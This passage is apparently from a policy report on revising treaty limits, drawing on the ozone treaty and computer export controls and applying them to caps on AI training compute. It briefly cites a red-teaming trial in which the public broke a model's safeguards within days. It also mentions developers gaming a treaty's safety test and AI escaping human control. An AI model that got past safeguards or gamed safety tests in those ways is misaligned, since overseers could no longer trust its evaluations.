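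The 1987 text of *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, froze each country's CFC use at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The cut to 50% would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of CFC use, voted to stop it. A deadlock would therefore have left the cut in place.

The protocol also has a procedure for tightening limits:

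1. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years.
2. Any party can use their findings to propose an *adjustment*, a change to the limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers. The secretariat circulates proposals at least six months before a meeting.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change.
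4. The change binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. No parliament has to ratify it.

The parties changed the voting rule in 1990. Until then, a two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the world's consumption, which gave the largest users a near-veto. UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), the text of the London Amendment, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. The amendment also created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs and confirmed that they could comply ten years later. China and India, which had stayed out, joined soon afterwards. The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably made it harder for one country to hold out.

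Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The table lists the main changes. Dates are for richer countries unless noted otherwise, and the phase-outs had small exemptions.

| Meeting | Tighter limits on chemicals already covered | Additions that needed ratification |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) to end by 2000 | More CFCs and two solvents |
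| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs to end by 1996 and halons by 1994 | HCFCs (milder substitutes for CFCs) and methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| Vienna, 1995 | HCFC cap reduced; methyl bromide to end by 2010 | None |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide to end by 2005 | Licences for trade in the chemicals |
| Beijing, 1999 | Smaller allowances for extra production | Another chemical, and a limit on HCFC production |
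| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs in developing countries to end by 2030, not 2040 | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | HFCs, which replaced CFCs and warm the climate |

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take effect much faster than amendments. One set of adjustments, adopted on 7 December 1995, took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). The Kigali Amendment was adopted in October 2016 and entered into force for Canada in January 2019 (Canada Treaty Series, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer*, 2019). The United States ratified it only in 2022.

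The science explains much of the tightening. By spring 1988, measurements from aircraft and satellites had tied the ozone loss to chlorine from CFCs, and a cut of half was clearly too small. Industry also changed its position. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and companies with substitutes to sell gained from a faster phase-out. Without the substitutes, the procedure would probably have produced much smaller cuts, because it lets the parties tighten limits quickly but gives them no reason to do so.

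Even this procedure may be too slow for AI. A proposal must wait at least six months for a vote, and if adopted it normally takes effect six months later. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, measured time horizons rise about tenfold in a year. An expert review every four years would be far too infrequent.

### Limits on exported computers

Governments moved the limits on computer exports in the opposite direction. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of fast computers to communist countries, partly because weapons designers used them. They measured speed by a "processing data rate" in megabits per second until 1991, then switched to *MTOPS*, millions of theoretical operations per second, which counts different kinds of arithmetic. The United States defined a supercomputer as a machine above 195 MTOPS in 1991 and raised the threshold to 1,500 in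 1994.

From January 1996 Washington sorted the world into four groups of countries. The third group included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and sellers needed a licence to export anything above these speeds to it:

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
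| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Officials raised the limit for military buyers 95-fold in about six years, mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a computer that the US government had classed as a weapon. Buyers could also link many slower computers into a fast one, which a limit on single machines did not cover. American manufacturers wanted higher limits because foreign rivals could sell equally fast computers and each month of delay meant lost sales.

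Congress slowed the process with a 1997 law. The law required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group, and made the president wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising that threshold. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. A 180-day wait would be more serious for AI, because measured time horizons would triple in that time.

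In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with *adjusted peak performance*, after the countries that coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to the change. The new measure counts only high-precision operations and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors, which are designed for long rows of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The first limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, or 2.5 trillion unweighted operations per second on a non-vector processor. By the early 2020s the limit was 70 trillion, about 93 times higher.

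Raising an export limit can make sense when the limit is meant to preserve a lead, because banning something a rival can buy elsewhere does not preserve it. But these increases did not mean that the computers had become less useful to weapons designers. American laboratories had designed much of their nuclear arsenal on machines slower than a desktop computer from 2000. A limit that marks a danger level should not rise merely because more people can reach it. If AI developers everywhere could train a dangerous model cheaply, governments would have the same practical reason to abandon the limit, even though the danger would be greater than when they set it.

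The metric later changed again, this time to tighten the rules. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China, based on limits on a chip's computing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later the United States dropped the connection test and added one for performance relative to chip size, which covered those versions. It could do this quickly because it needed no other state's consent, whereas a treaty partner would have had a say in every change.

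### When to relax a limit on AI

A pause on AI development would also need a way to end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, presented at a workshop in July, Finke (2026) examined when states should raise a limit on training compute. He assumed a cap like that of Scher and colleagues, signed by the NATO countries and China, with some weaker AI states outside. He surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment and found none that listed conditions for declaring success and ending the agreement. The treaties mainly cover what happens if a state wants to leave early.

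Finke graded seven possible conditions for raising the limit on four criteria. He gave the most weight to accuracy, meaning that the condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop, followed by respect for sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent. The last column here, based partly on his discussion, adds who could block or exploit each condition.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Who could block or exploit it |
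|---|---|---|---|
| None: change only if every party agrees | Medium | High | Any party can block |
| A fixed term | Low | High | Any party can refuse to extend it, if extension needs consent |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | A party that has prepared in secret |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Anyone willing to cause an incident |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | A state whose membership is essential |
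| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Whoever judges the progress |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | Any party can reject the proposed conditions |

Finke recommends combining several of these. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

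A five-year term is close to the average that Onderco reports for security treaties with an end date, and it should be easier to negotiate than a permanent deal if Fearon is right. But a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the fifth year would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today (3⁵ is 243), unless their proposed research ban slowed progress.

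Finke warns that developers who expect a deal to lapse would spend its last months preparing to race, and that lobbyists would focus their efforts on the expiry date. The state with the most chips on that date would gain most from letting the deal lapse. A state short of chips would gain from an extension if it could use the time to build or buy more. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about whether to extend.

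**Expert judgement.** States could appoint a council to estimate, for example, the chance that AI causes human extinction over 25 years, with and without the limit. They could then lift the limit if it no longer reduced that chance much. Finke expects governments to resist this, because the council might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from them, or be more or less cautious. The ozone treaty avoids the problem by having experts report and governments vote. An AI council that reported every few months could keep up better than the ozone panels, but its members would be judging models that had existed for only weeks. Governments that were content with the current limit could also delay a change by asking for another report.

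**Progress in safety** is the only condition that Finke graded high for accuracy, because it concerns the reason for the limit. His possible tests include mathematical proofs that a system cannot do certain things and a full account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers. A more practical test would be to pay people to break a model's safeguards. In a trial by Zou and colleagues that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

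If a treaty had accepted the private trial as proof, it would have raised its limit because of a result that held up for less than a week in public. Companies would also have strong reasons to pass the treaty's test, whether or not passing made their models safe. A result for today's models may not hold for the more capable models that a higher limit would allow. Raising the limit in small steps, as Finke suggests, reduces that risk if the parties repeat the tests at every step.

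**Withdrawal on notice.** Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a state outside the agreement began building one, the members would have time to respond. At METR's pace, the time horizon doubles a little more than once in four months. However, a member planning to leave can get a head start by stockpiling chips and writing its training code before giving notice, since its rivals start preparing only when they hear.

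Arms treaties had similar withdrawal clauses, with six months' notice in START I and three in New START. The United States used such a clause to leave the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002. In the economic model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the best agreement involves less cooperation from the start when a country may later leave. Finke would omit the clause if no outside state could realistically build frontier AI.

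Incidents and joint projects look less promising as conditions for changing the limit. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors, so a condition that required no incidents might never be met. If the condition were a joint project, any state whose participation was essential could keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

### What happens when two states disagree

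The ozone treaty has almost 200 parties, so a majority can overrule a reluctant one. An agreement between the United States and China would have only two, so either could veto any change. What happens if they deadlock would therefore matter more than the voting rule. The European Commission, by contrast, can start to amend the EU's compute threshold without a rival power's consent.

A fixed compute cap allows more capable AI each year, which suits the government that wanted a higher cap. If the limit expires, as in Finke's proposal, that government gets its way sooner, because it can refuse both the new conditions and the extension and wait for the limit to lapse. A more cautious government could insist that the limit stay in force until both sides agree to lift it, but that would give a veto to whichever side gained more from the pause.

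The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol suggests a different default, in which the agreement schedules the tightening and the parties must consent to stop it. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that fell threefold a year would be about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. The capability it allowed would stay roughly constant if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year. The parties could also tie the rate to published estimates of algorithmic progress, much as climate negotiators take methane's global warming potential from the IPCC, but they would have to trust whoever made the estimates.

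This automatic schedule for lowering the cap would work for only about four years. By then the cap would have fallen to about 10²² FLOP, which the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored can reach in about a week. Inspectors would face the problem that defeated the computer export limits, when ordinary equipment became powerful enough to exceed them. The schedule might still be worth having for those years, but Fearon's argument applies to it too, because a government that expects the schedule to run will bargain harder over the starting number.

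A limit on tested capability doesn't need to change when training becomes cheaper, as long as it names a real skill, such as completing a particular kind of cyberattack. The parties would revise the test to keep up with better elicitation methods, and change the limit only if their view of the danger changed or safeguards improved. They would still need a way to settle disputes over the test.

### The numbers compared

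The table lists the main numbers that governments or their official advisers have adopted in these cases. It counts changes to the number, but not changes in how people measured it, except where noted.

These are mostly agreements that states concluded, so the table overstates how often such limits succeed. The talks that began in 1958 on banning all nuclear tests never produced an agreed threshold for suspicious earthquakes, START II's limit of 3,500 warheads never took effect, and the Copenhagen conference failed to produce a binding climate treaty. Other attempts probably ended before anyone proposed a number, and there is little record of them.

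| Number | First value and year | Revisions | Direction | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British drink-driving limit | 80 mg, 1967 | None in England, one in Scotland | Down | Less tolerance of risk |
| American states' drink-driving limits | 150 mg, late 1930s | Two in most states, three in Utah | Down | New science and less tolerance of risk |
| ICRP radiation limit for workers | 0.2 roentgen a day (about 500 mSv a year), 1934 | Three cuts | Down | New science |
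| ICRP radiation limit for the public | 5 mSv a year, 1977 | One | Down | Stricter use of the risk estimate |
| ICRP limit for workers' eyes | 300 mSv a year, 1977 | Two | Down | New science |
| European sulphur emissions | 30% cut, 1985 | One, to national ceilings | Mostly tighter | New science, then bargaining |
| Global warming | 2°C, adopted by the EU in 1996 | One, adding 1.5°C | Down | New bargaining, then new science |
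| Methane's value against carbon dioxide | 21, 1997 | Two | Up | New science |
| Size of a battleship | 35,000 tons, 1922 | One | Up | New bargaining after Japan left |
| Long-range nuclear launchers | 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet, 1972 | Three, each counting differently | Down overall | New technology and bargaining |
| Long-range nuclear warheads | 6,000 each, 1991 | Two, then expiry in 2026 | Down | New bargaining |
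| Underground nuclear tests | 150 kilotons, 1974 | None | None | Only the yield estimates changed |
| CFC use | 50% of the 1986 level, 1987 | Two | Down to zero | New science and new technology |
| Speed of exported computers | 195 MTOPS, 1991 | More than ten, and a new metric | Up | New technology |
| US reporting threshold for AI training | 10²⁶ operations, 2023 | Withdrawn in 2025 | None | New president |
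| EU threshold for AI training | 10²⁵ FLOP, 2024 | None so far | None | Review pending |
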